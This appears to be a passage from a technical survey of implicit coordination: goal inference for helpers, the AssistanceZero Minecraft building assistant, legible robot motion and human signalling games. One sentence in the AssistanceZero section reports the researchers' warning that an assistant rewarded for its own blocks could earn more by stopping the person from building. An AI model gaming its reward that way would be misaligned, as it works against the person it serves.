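Often there is no useful shared step left, and the helper has to choose between committing to a goal and waiting. Say that the right choice gains $G$, the wrong one loses $L$, and the helper's belief in the likelier of two goals is $p$. Committing now is worth, on average,

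$$pG - (1 - p)L = p(G + L) - L$$

The helper could instead wait one step, at a cost of $d$, and then commit to whichever goal the partner's next action favours. If that action favours the true goal with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$q(G + L) - L - d$$

Committing is therefore better when

$$p > q - \frac{d}{G + L}$$

In the kitchen, $G = 6$, $L = 4$ and $d = 1$. With β = 1, a step left or right favours the true goal with probability 0.88, so the threshold is 0.88 − 0.1 = 0.78. At a belief of 0.5 the helper should wait. After one step left the belief is 0.88, and it should fetch the tomatoes. Watching one more step would only delay the helper, since even a step right would bring the belief back to 0.5 and give it no reason to prefer mushrooms. If the next step were certain to reveal the order, $q$ would be 1 and the threshold 0.9, so the helper should wait even at a belief of 0.88.

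The helper may also be free to do nothing at all. Then helping has to be better than nothing on average, which requires

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If fetching the wrong vegetable ruined the soup and wasted 24 steps, this threshold would be 0.8. At a belief of 0.88, fetching tomatoes right away would save 2.4 steps on average, but watching one more step and staying out of the way if the cook turned right would save 3.3. The risk of a serious mistake therefore makes it worth waiting even when the helper already has a good idea of the goal.

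A helper can also probe by asking a question or by putting a tomato on the counter to see whether the cook takes it. The formula for waiting also covers probing, with $d$ as the loss from probing and $q$ as the reliability of the answer. The averaging method never probes just to gain information, because each $Q_g$ is calculated as if the helper will know from the next step on that the goal is $g$ and act as well as possible for it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* accepts this limitation because its user steers the robot all the time, which supplies information anyway. The limitation would matter more with a partner who rarely does anything informative.

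### Keeping several goals in mind

The rules for waiting work only if the helper's probabilities are realistic. Zhang and colleagues trained the small language model behind their household helper to list possible goals with a probability for each, without telling it the true goals. They rewarded it for listing goals that made the person's actions likely, as in Bayes' rule, and that were plausible in a home. Without the plausibility check, the model could have scored well by listing every object in the house as part of the goal. They also rewarded it for spreading its probabilities over several goals.

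With a simulated person, the full method gave a 19.1% speedup. When the model named only its best guess, the speedup fell to 10.3%, because the helper committed too early. Without the bonus for spreading the probabilities, the speedup fell to 5.2%. The model still listed several goals, but it became too confident in one of them.

A helper that changes its guess too often is just as unhelpful. In a simpler grid game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, two large general-purpose models of the time, gave no speedup when they had to answer without extended reasoning. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up before the task ended. In the household task, the same models gave speedups of 9.4% and 17.7%, so they could infer goals well enough to help there.

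Some researchers avoid the problem by not inferring a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that acting on a slightly wrong reward function can do serious harm, and trains assistants to increase the person's influence over what happens next. Such an assistant might clear the counter and open doors, which would help with either soup. But once the order is obvious, an assistant that infers goals can do more than keep the cook's options open.

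### AssistanceZero and the building game

All of these methods are easier when there are few possible goals. Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues asked in *AssistanceZero* whether an assistant could handle about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Previous assistance games had fewer than 20.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, a person and an assistant build a house in a Minecraft world of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the world and the person's actions. Both can move, place blocks and break them, and they share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers kept some out of training to use as tests.

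A right block gains as much as a wrong one loses, so placing a block brings an immediate gain, on average, when the assistant is more than 50% sure the block is right. For some jobs, the assistant can be that sure early. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside without knowing anything about the roof. Decorations are harder, because the assistant has to know exactly what the person wants.

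The assistant's neural network gives a probability for each kind of block at each location, rather than rating whole houses. This takes only 11,000 numbers. They don't record which blocks go together, such as whether two walls must match. But the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location, and the network revises all its predictions as it sees more of the person's work.

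The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates how much reward is still to come. The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. It adapts the search from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess. AlphaZero always knows the rules and the score, but here the search has to guess what the person will do and which blocks are correct. Each simulation goes like this:

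1. The search picks an assistant action that has scored well in earlier simulations, or one that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out how the world would change.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the blocks that the person might want.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is new to the search, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
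5. It uses the total to update the average score of every action along the way.

After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. The person's simulated actions are added to the network's input history, so they change its later predictions about the house. Unlike simple averaging, the search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn from the person's next move.

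During training, the assistant builds houses with a simulated person. Its network then learns to predict the actual house, what the person did and the reward that followed, and to suggest the actions that the search rated highest. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the network's predictions drifted towards the most recent houses, so they added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant did 25% of the building work. Its share fell to 18% without the penalty and to about zero without the network's memory of earlier steps.

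### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that trains with an unrealistic simulated person will learn to misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped. The researchers then compared several kinds of simulated person.

People finished 42% of a house in five minutes. A program trained only to earn reward finished 96%, while one trained to imitate the recordings finished 17%, because its small errors added up. A combination of imitation and search finished 44% and predicted people's actions nearly as well as pure imitation did.

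Assistants trained with the pure reward-seekers did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with other simulated people. One of these reward-seekers approximated a Boltzmann policy, so the assumption that describes people's judgements in small mazes was a poor model of how people build here. A noisier version might have done better, since this one built far faster than any participant.

### Results with simulated and real people

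Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. Both assisted the simulated person that only imitated the recordings. The researchers then switched to the simulated person that combined imitation with search, and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on how companies train language models. One predicted what a person would do next, like autocomplete. The other started from that model and learned to copy the experienced human helper. In the table, the person's actions are blocks placed or broken.

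| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Copies human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
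| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Basic PPO built nothing useful. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The best version in the table was rewarded only for blocks it placed itself and had extra training in placing the right ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant for its own blocks is dangerous, because it could get more reward by stopping the person from building.

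AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. The comparison with the assistant that copied a human helper is less convincing because that assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human helper, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it.

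They then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that copied a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order of the four conditions varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

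Participants were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest. Breaking the block was an implicit signal of how high the walls should be, though nobody had programmed the assistant to treat it as one.

The simulated person's policy stayed fixed while the assistant trained, so the study shows how well an assistant can learn to read people, but not how much more the pair could achieve if both adapted. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse the case where both learn. Their guarantee holds for any learning algorithm on the assistant's side whose average loss relative to the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They do not test it in a game of this size.

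The company Gensyn has since released an open-source assistant for the same kind of building game. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant starts out knowing little more than the game's commands and trains on recordings of its user after each session. This could help it learn one person's habits, which a single simulated person cannot represent, but Gensyn gives no scores to show whether it does.

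## Movements altered to reveal their goal

When two goals call for the same first movements, the informed partner can often reveal the goal sooner by altering the movement. For example, someone reaching for the right-hand one of two jars can swing their hand out to the right, so that it no longer seems to be heading for the left-hand jar. The hand still ends up on the intended jar, so the same movement achieves the goal and implicitly signals it along the way.

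In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. A straight reach for the right-hand jar is predictable but not very legible, because for most of the way it looks almost the same as a reach for the left-hand jar.

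### Scoring a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, expressed legibility as a number. For a path $\xi$ that takes time $T$ and ends at the true goal $g^*$, the score is

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here $\xi_{0 \to t}$ is the part of the path that the observer has seen by time $t$, and $P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})$ is the observer's resulting belief in the true goal. The weight $f(t)$ makes early moments count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest $f(t) = T - t$, which falls steadily to zero by the end of the movement, when the goal is obvious anyway. Dividing by the total weight gives a weighted average between 0 and 1.

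The belief comes from Bayes' rule, applied to stretches of path instead of single actions. The observer expects efficient paths, and each extra unit of cost makes a path exponentially less probable. If the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the belief in each goal $g$ is approximately proportional to

$$P(g)\, e^{V_g(S) - V_g(Q)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the belief before the movement began and $V_g(Q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $g$ from $Q$. The exponent therefore measures how much closer the movement has brought the hand to that goal. The effort already spent doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever goal the hand is heading for.

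### A reach towards one of two jars

Suppose that two jars stand 10 cm apart, 60 cm in front of the informed partner's hand, with the hand's starting point midway between them. The partner wants the right-hand jar. Let the cost of a path be its length in centimetres, and let the observer start out thinking that the jars are equally likely. The belief in the right-hand jar is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_L - d_R)}}$$

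where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the hand's distances from the left and right jars.

The partner could move their hand straight to the jar, a distance of about 60.2 cm. They could also move it first to a point 30 cm forward and 15 cm to the right, then turn towards the jar. This path is about 65.2 cm long, which is 8% longer than the direct one.

| Distance moved forward | Belief on the straight path | Belief on the bent path |
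|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 30 cm | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 45 cm | 0.91 | over 0.99 |

Halfway through the straight reach, the observer would still guess the wrong jar about three times in ten. If the hand moves at a constant speed, the legibility score is about 0.63 for the straight path and 0.82 for the bent one.

Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on what the other partner does with the information. Suppose this partner has to fetch the matching lid and sets off when 90% sure which jar is the goal. The pair finish when they have both the jar and the lid. If the hand moves at 20 cm per second, the straight reach takes 3.0 seconds and the bent one 3.3. The partner becomes 90% sure after 2.2 seconds on the straight path and after 1.0 second on the bent one.

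If fetching the lid takes 3 seconds, the pair finish after 5.2 seconds with the straight reach and 4.0 with the bent one. The detour adds a quarter of a second to the first partner's reach but lets the pair finish more than a second sooner. If the lid is close by and takes only half a second to fetch, it will be ready before the jar in either case, so the detour makes the pair finish later. The pair finish at the same time with either path when the lid takes about 1 second to fetch.

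The legibility score accounts for none of this. It is higher when the observer forms an early, confident belief about the goal, even if the observer has no use for that belief, so the path with the highest score may not yield the most shared reward.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that a path needs more exaggeration when the possible goals are close together and when the reach is short. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because bending either way would suggest one of the others.

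### Too much exaggeration

A wasteful path never looks suspicious to the observer in the model, because effort already spent cancels out of the belief. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example with two goals, which uses a cost based on squared speed, a program that maximizes the score can always improve it by swinging out further. Real observers would eventually wonder whether the robot had broken down or was doing something else, but the model cannot represent this because it considers only the two goals.

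Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore capped how inefficient the path could become. To choose the cap, they showed 320 people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video as soon as they knew which. The caps ranged from one that allowed only the efficient path up to 320, and participants scored higher for answering both correctly and early. Scores rose until the cap reached 40, with no further gain above that.

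Scores did not clearly fall at the highest cap, apparently because most people stopped those videos almost at once, before the strangest part of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed another 90 people the first half of the movement. Participants were more confident about the goal with a cap of 40 than with either the efficient path or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal.

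An earlier test with 432 people compared one predictable and one legible reach by each of three characters, which were a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. On the same kind of score, the legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable reaches was statistically significant but small. It was smallest for the human, perhaps because people have firm expectations about how humans move and lose confidence when a movement departs even slightly from them.

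People did not find HERB's "predictable" reach any more expected than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought the hand was too big to go straight there without knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. This disagreement is a more basic problem, because a robot can only depart from the expected path in an informative way if it knows what its partner expects.

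In video studies, the partner only watches. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot on a physical task. Predictable and legible motion improved the team's performance, and participants reported more trust and comfort.

### How people signal through movement

People exaggerate in much the same way when they know something that a partner doesn't. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) asked two people to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, either at its narrow top or at its wide base. Only one person, the leader, knew which. The researchers recorded the movements of both hands and found that leaders exaggerated their grip opening and the speed and size of their movements, even though nobody had told them to signal.

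In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) had pairs tap a sequence of targets in time with each other. Again, only the leader knew where the next target was. Leaders moved in larger arcs than they needed to and adjusted the exaggeration to the distance between the hand and the next target.

A leader might make bigger movements because they are trying harder or feel responsible for the pair. The tapping result is harder to explain this way, because general effort would not vary with the distance to the target. A partner who sees the start of an unusually high arc can judge from it how far the hand will go.

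*Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) offers a theory of why people alter their movements to reveal their goals. Two people carrying a table can show each other where they want to put it by pushing a little harder in that direction, and parents exaggerate their vowels when they talk to small children. In each case, the signaller gives up some efficiency so that the other person can more easily recognize what is coming. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that people choose the movement that best balances this lost efficiency against the benefit to the joint action.

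This reasoning resembles that of an assistance game, where teaching is worthwhile only if it improves what the partner does. It also provides a reason to stop exaggerating, which the legibility score lacks. A person weighing the benefits of exaggeration against its drawbacks would stop once the partner had understood. The theory predicts little or no signalling when the goal is already obvious, and more when the efficient movement is ambiguous.

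Vesper (2016) likewise suggests that signals of this kind may matter most when one partner knows more than the other. In earlier experiments, people signalled through the size and direction of a movement and the opening of the grip, all of which a partner has to see. Vesper argues that a leader could use timing instead when the partner can't see, for example by prolonging a movement to indicate a particular target.

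### Exaggerating only when it helps

Robots can now adjust how legible their movements are. Several recent systems use *diffusion models*, which learn from example paths and produce a new one by refining random noise step by step. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained one with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible.

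In a simulated task with a robot arm and two blocks, turning up the dial steadily improved the legibility score. At the top setting, the arm kept about as far from the wrong block as it did with *Legibility Diffuser*, an earlier system designed to always be as clear as possible. When reaching for the red block, it scored 3.88 on a measure of this separation, compared with 3.85 for *Legibility Diffuser* and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model. All of them reached the right block every time.

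*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a robot should exaggerate its movement to reveal its goal, a choice otherwise left to a person. The system draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The researchers measured the results with a single score that rewards both distance from the wrong object and a short path, with more weight on the short path when the objects are far apart.

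| Robot's behaviour | Objects easily confused | Objects easy to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Always legible | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Legible only when needed | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The robot that always moved legibly scored worst when the objects were easy to tell apart, because its detours then served no purpose. This fits the cost-benefit theory, but the score includes the same trade-off, so the result mainly shows that the system works as designed. Neither team tested whether people found the paths clearer. The adaptive system took an average of 5 seconds to compute its movement on a real arm, which is slow for a partner waiting to help.

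### Revealing what the partner needs to know

A movement can make a goal clear without helping the partner, if the partner's next decision depends on something else. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. One version of the robot moved to make its destination clear. Three others showed which side they would pass on, and two of these adapted to the person's movements. A fifth version did not signal.

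Goyal and colleagues measured how early a person and a robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, counting back from the moment they were closest. They were on course 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before that moment when the robot signalled a side, 0.3 seconds before when it gave no signal, and 0.1 seconds before when it signalled its destination. People also changed speed more abruptly around the destination-signalling robot than around those that signalled a side, and they rated it less competent than the adaptive ones. In a hallway, people can already see that the robot is going to the other end, but they need to know whether to step left or right.

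The timing measure was added after the main analysis. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants directly whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ between versions.

Some of the benefit may have come from the robot following local custom, since most encounters ended with the robot and the person passing on the same customary side. However, one version signalled a side chosen at random, used the customary side in only about half of its encounters, and still settled them earlier than the robot that did not signal. The possibility that people were responding to the extra room is harder to rule out. The signalling robots contributed more to avoiding a collision, and a robot that moves aside early both shows its intention and clears the way.

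A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Despite the distraction, encounters were still settled earlier with the two adaptive robots (2.4 and 1.8 seconds ahead) than with the silent one (0.8 seconds ahead). People also walked more smoothly beside the adaptive robots, although the difference was statistically significant for only one of them. Unlike the first group, they did not rate any robot better than another. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

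*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that legible motion did not bring the benefits the researchers expected when people supervised a robot. The study asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push it in the right direction whenever it was about to make a mistake. Some people saw legible movements, others saw predictable ones, and the rest saw movements that hid the goal. The robot was either competent, on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts, or incompetent, at 25%.

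Wang and colleagues expected that people would correct a legible robot sooner and predict its failures better, but they found no evidence for either. With the competent robot, which usually got things right, the first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the incompetent robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Competence had a clear effect on timing, as people corrected the competent robot sooner. Legibility did affect how people corrected the robot. People who pushed harder generally also corrected it more precisely, but with the incompetent robot this link was weaker when the motion was legible than when it was predictable.

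With only 10 people in each combination of conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Legibility also had little chance to help in this task. When people stepped in, the arm had typically covered between 84% and 96% of its path, when even a straight movement has usually revealed its goal. And in half of the planned failures, the arm was going to miss the holes altogether, often by landing near the right one, and a movement that clearly points towards the correct hole doesn't warn people of such a miss.

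### Showing a person what the robot has understood

Movement can also carry information back from the uninformed partner. In shared control, a person with limited mobility steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it. The person knows the goal but not what the robot has inferred. If the robot has inferred the right object, the person could let go of the joystick, but a straight movement towards two neighbouring objects doesn't show which one the robot is aiming for.

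Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the robot's help reveal its best guess, $\hat{g}$. At each moment, the robot chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\lambda \left[ \log P(a \mid s, \hat{g}) - \max_{g \neq \hat{g}} \log P(a \mid s, g) \right] + Q(a)$$

The probabilities come from the same Boltzmann model that the robot uses to interpret the person. The expression in brackets is large when the action is likely for someone who wants $\hat{g}$ but unlikely for someone who wants the next most plausible object. $Q(a)$ is higher the closer the action brings the arm to $\hat{g}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clarity. The robot computes this from the current situation alone, so it can respond to each new joystick input without planning a whole path. It also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object, and it takes over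 completely if the person lets go.

In a simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused each attempt halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood and which object it was heading for. With ordinary help, participants said the robot had understood in 38% of attempts and correctly identified the object in 54%, barely above chance. Both figures rose to 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with high legibility. Average collaboration ratings were about 7 out of 10 at both the moderate and high settings, but some participants found the robot too assertive at the high setting.

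The researchers then tested a real robot arm with 15 people and two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced the effort people put into the joystick by 27%, but increased the time to reach the box by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. That could be worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. A legible mistake should be easier to notice, which is one reason for the design. But the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the person might see the error sooner and have to push harder to correct it.

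### Motion compared with words and lights

A robot that can talk or display text may have little need to change its path to signal its goal. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several kinds of signal on one four-legged robot. They showed 210 people short videos of it at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move, and asked what it would do next. The robot followed the same route in every version of a scene, but in some it leaned, crouched or stretched out its arm, and in others it used lights, spoken words or text on a screen.

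| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Body movement tripled the number of correct predictions but still produced far fewer than speech or text. Cohen and colleagues had not optimized the movements for legibility, so better-designed movements might narrow the gap. They also warn that online videos may favour speech and text, which are harder to hear or read on a real street with noise and awkward viewing angles, and that both help only people who know the language.

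The movements did not make people more confident in their answers. Average confidence was 4.2 out of 7 with body movement and 4.7 with no signal, compared with more than 5.5 for speech and text. Viewers could tell that a sign reading "turning left" was a message, but a robot might lean left for many reasons. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the signals.

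## How people recognise an action as a message

Before uninformed partners can work out what an implicit signal means, they have to notice that it is a signal. For example, a cook who knows the order might tap the mushroom crate twice on the way to fetch onions. A colleague who assumes that every movement serves the cooking will look for a practical reason, such as a loose lid, while one who realizes the tap is a message can guess the order at once.

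The main cue is that the action is a poor way to achieve anything practical but makes sense as communication. An observer who uses inverse planning normally compares practical goals and settles on one of them. To recognize a message, the observer also has to allow for the possibility that none of them fits. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, calculate the probability that a movement $a$ is practical as

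$$P(\text{practical} \mid a) \propto P(\text{practical}) \sum_{g} P(a \mid g)\, P(g)$$

where each $g$ is a practical goal, such as reaching a particular place. The sum is small when the movement would be unlikely under every practical goal. Inefficiency alone isn't enough. Someone who zigzags towards a door is still getting closer to it, but someone who keeps walking up and down the same line isn't getting closer to anything.

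Royka and colleagues showed people a moving dot, described as a person walking seen from above, and asked them to rate how likely it was that the walker was communicating with an observer. The ratings correlated at 0.80 with how far a path departed from the shortest route, and they rose when the dot repeated a movement. In another version, barriers gave the walker a practical reason for the same detours, and the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7. People therefore considered whether the path had a practical explanation as well as how odd it looked.

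The researchers also filmed a woman making hand movements, such as wiping her hands, and asked viewers whether someone else was in the room with her. When she made the movement in the usual way, viewers in the United States said yes in 25% of trials. When she made it in an unusual position and repeated it, the figure rose to 95%. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, it rose from 32% to 79%.

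These studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, which Royka and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Many implicit signals serve both goals. A colleague who sees the cook fetch a tomato before the onion can infer the order without realizing the cook meant to send a message.

### Showing a task and doing it

A person demonstrating a task is both doing it and communicating with an observer. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues gave people a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe to cross and others reduced their score. Some participants only had to do the task. Others also had to show an observer which colours were safe.

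People who were only doing the task tended to take efficient routes, which could leave an observer unsure about several colours. People who were demonstrating the task took detours across safe tiles. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs also learned more from these detours, even though they are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment used a simulated human to give instructive demonstrations, and Ho and colleagues' results suggest that real people make similar changes without being given a formula.

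### The Tacit Communication Game

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the person demonstrating the task could reveal a safe colour by walking on it. Signalling is harder when the informed partner's own task has no natural connection with what the other partner needs to know. De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues designed the Tacit Communication Game to study this case (*Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication*, 2010).

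Two players each have a token on a three-by-three board. Only one of them, the sender, sees where both tokens must end up and which way they must face. The sender can inform the other player, the receiver, only by moving the sender's own token. In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) describe a version in which the sender has unlimited time to plan and then five seconds to move. The receiver watches, places the second token, and both learn whether the whole arrangement is right.

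Suppose the sender's circle belongs in the top left corner and the receiver's rectangle in the bottom right. The sender might move to the bottom right, pause there, and then go to the top left. The pause doesn't help the circle reach its corner, so the receiver can take it as a message about the rectangle. De Ruiter and colleagues call such parts of an action "instrumentally dysfunctional". They found that players communicated well, especially when senders received feedback on whether the receiver had understood.

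In the data that Blokpoel and colleagues analysed, 23 pairs played 80 rounds each, swapping roles every round. On average, pairs got 72% of rounds right, excluding one pair that did exceptionally badly. Individual pairs ranged from 31 to 75 correct rounds. A random guess at both the square and the direction of a triangle would be right only about 3% of the time.

Senders most often showed where the receiver's token belonged by pausing on that square. Showing which way it should face was harder. If both tokens were the same shape, the sender could turn their own token to match. But in 53 of the 80 rounds, the sender had a circle, which looks the same whichever way it turns, and the receiver had a triangle. Most senders then moved from the target square to a neighbouring one and back, which Blokpoel and colleagues call a wiggle. For most pairs, the direction of the wiggle showed where the triangle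 should point. A few pairs instead used the number of wiggles to show how many times to turn it.

Wiggles failed when the receiver mistook the neighbouring square for the target. From that square, the movement pointed the opposite way, so the receiver got both the place and the direction wrong. In the configurations the researchers ranked hardest, the triangle pointed outwards. If its target square was at the edge of the board, the circle had no square to step onto in that direction.

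In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025) replayed the sender's path to the receiver at a constant speed, so the sender could not signal by pausing. The receiver also knew where the sender had to finish, and only had to find a location. A correct answer earned each player 10 points minus the number of steps in the sender's path. The researchers tested two groups of 29 and 31 pairs and found three main kinds of message.

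| Message | Share of messages | Receiver found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Side trip to the receiver's goal and back out | 55–64% | 87–88% |
| Zigzag between the receiver's goal and the next square | 21–27% | 63–76% |
| Passing through the receiver's goal | 15–18% | 29–42% |

Side trips work well as signals because the sender has no other reason to visit the square. They are the natural choice when the receiver's goal lies off the sender's direct route, and part of their advantage comes from these rounds being easier. When the goal lies on the direct route, the sender would pass through it anyway, so nothing distinguishes it from the other squares on that route.

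In a row of four squares, A to D, the sender starts at A and must finish at D, while the receiver's goal is B. Going straight to D takes three steps and makes a correct answer worth 7 points, while zigzagging from A to B, C, back to B and then through C to D takes five steps and makes it worth 5. At the success rates in the table, the direct route would earn an average of 2.0 to 2.9 points and the zigzag 3.2 to 3.8, so the extra steps are worthwhile. But the zigzag visits B and C twice each, so the receiver still has to work out which one the sender means. The same ambiguity caused receivers to misread wiggles in the original game.

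Buidze and colleagues explain these messages with a model based on surprise. Observers expect a moving token to continue in the same direction and to approach the sender's goal. The simulated sender chooses steps that violate these expectations until it has marked the receiver's goal, and then takes the shortest route to its own goal. The model produced a mix of messages similar to the mix human senders produced. In the second group, receivers' pupils widened more at steps that were more surprising under the model.

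### The Embodied Communication Game

Receivers in the Tacit Communication Game have a big advantage because they know from the start that the other player's movements are meant to tell them something. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, removed this advantage in their Embodied Communication Game. Players had no assigned roles as sender or receiver and had to discover for themselves that they could use movement to communicate.

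Each player controls a stick figure in a box of four squares, which the computer colours red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and at least one colour always appears in both boxes. After each round, the computer reveals all the colours and then shuffles them. Four squares are too few for drawing letters, and a corner can't stand for a colour because the colours change places each round. Unlike in the kitchen, both players are partly informed.

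A pair's final score was its longest unbroken run of points in about 40 minutes of play. Seven of the 12 pairs learned to communicate and scored between 14 and 83. The other five scored no more than 7, even though all the players were fluent users of language.

Five of the successful pairs developed their codes in much the same way. At first, both players got into the habit of going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Eventually a player who had no red did something unexpected, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box, to say "no red". The other player noticed and chose a different colour too. Once the pair settled on a second colour, for example blue, the movement came to mean "blue". They then easily added signals for the last two colours. Players could also reply to a suggestion by signalling a different colour, and pairs that started to do this earlier had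 higher final scores. In the other two successful pairs, one player invented a whole code and kept using it until the partner worked it out.

The habit of going to red gave each player an expectation that the other could deliberately break, although the habit itself wasn't communication. To test how much this mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran the game with 12 new pairs and one hidden change. Whenever a pair scored on a colour, at least one player didn't have that colour in the next round, so always going to red could no longer earn two points in a row. The codes from the first experiment would have worked just as well, but only two pairs learned to communicate.

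Across both experiments, players in 17 pairs made repeated movements that seemed to be attempts to signal. The partner recognised the signal in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't. The researchers counted a signal as recognised only if the pair went on to build a code with it, so they may have missed players who recognised a signal but never worked out what it meant. The difference is large enough to suggest that a shared routine makes signals much easier to recognise. Likewise, a cook's tap on the mushroom crate will stand out more to a colleague who knows how the cook usually fetches onions.

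### Whether signalling requires theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what another person knows, wants and intends. Senders adjust their signals to who they think their partner is. In *Recipient design in tacit communication*, participants believed they were playing sometimes with a child and sometimes with an adult, but the same person played both roles and performed equally well in each. When senders thought their partner was a child, they spent longer on the communicative parts of their movements but not on the other parts.

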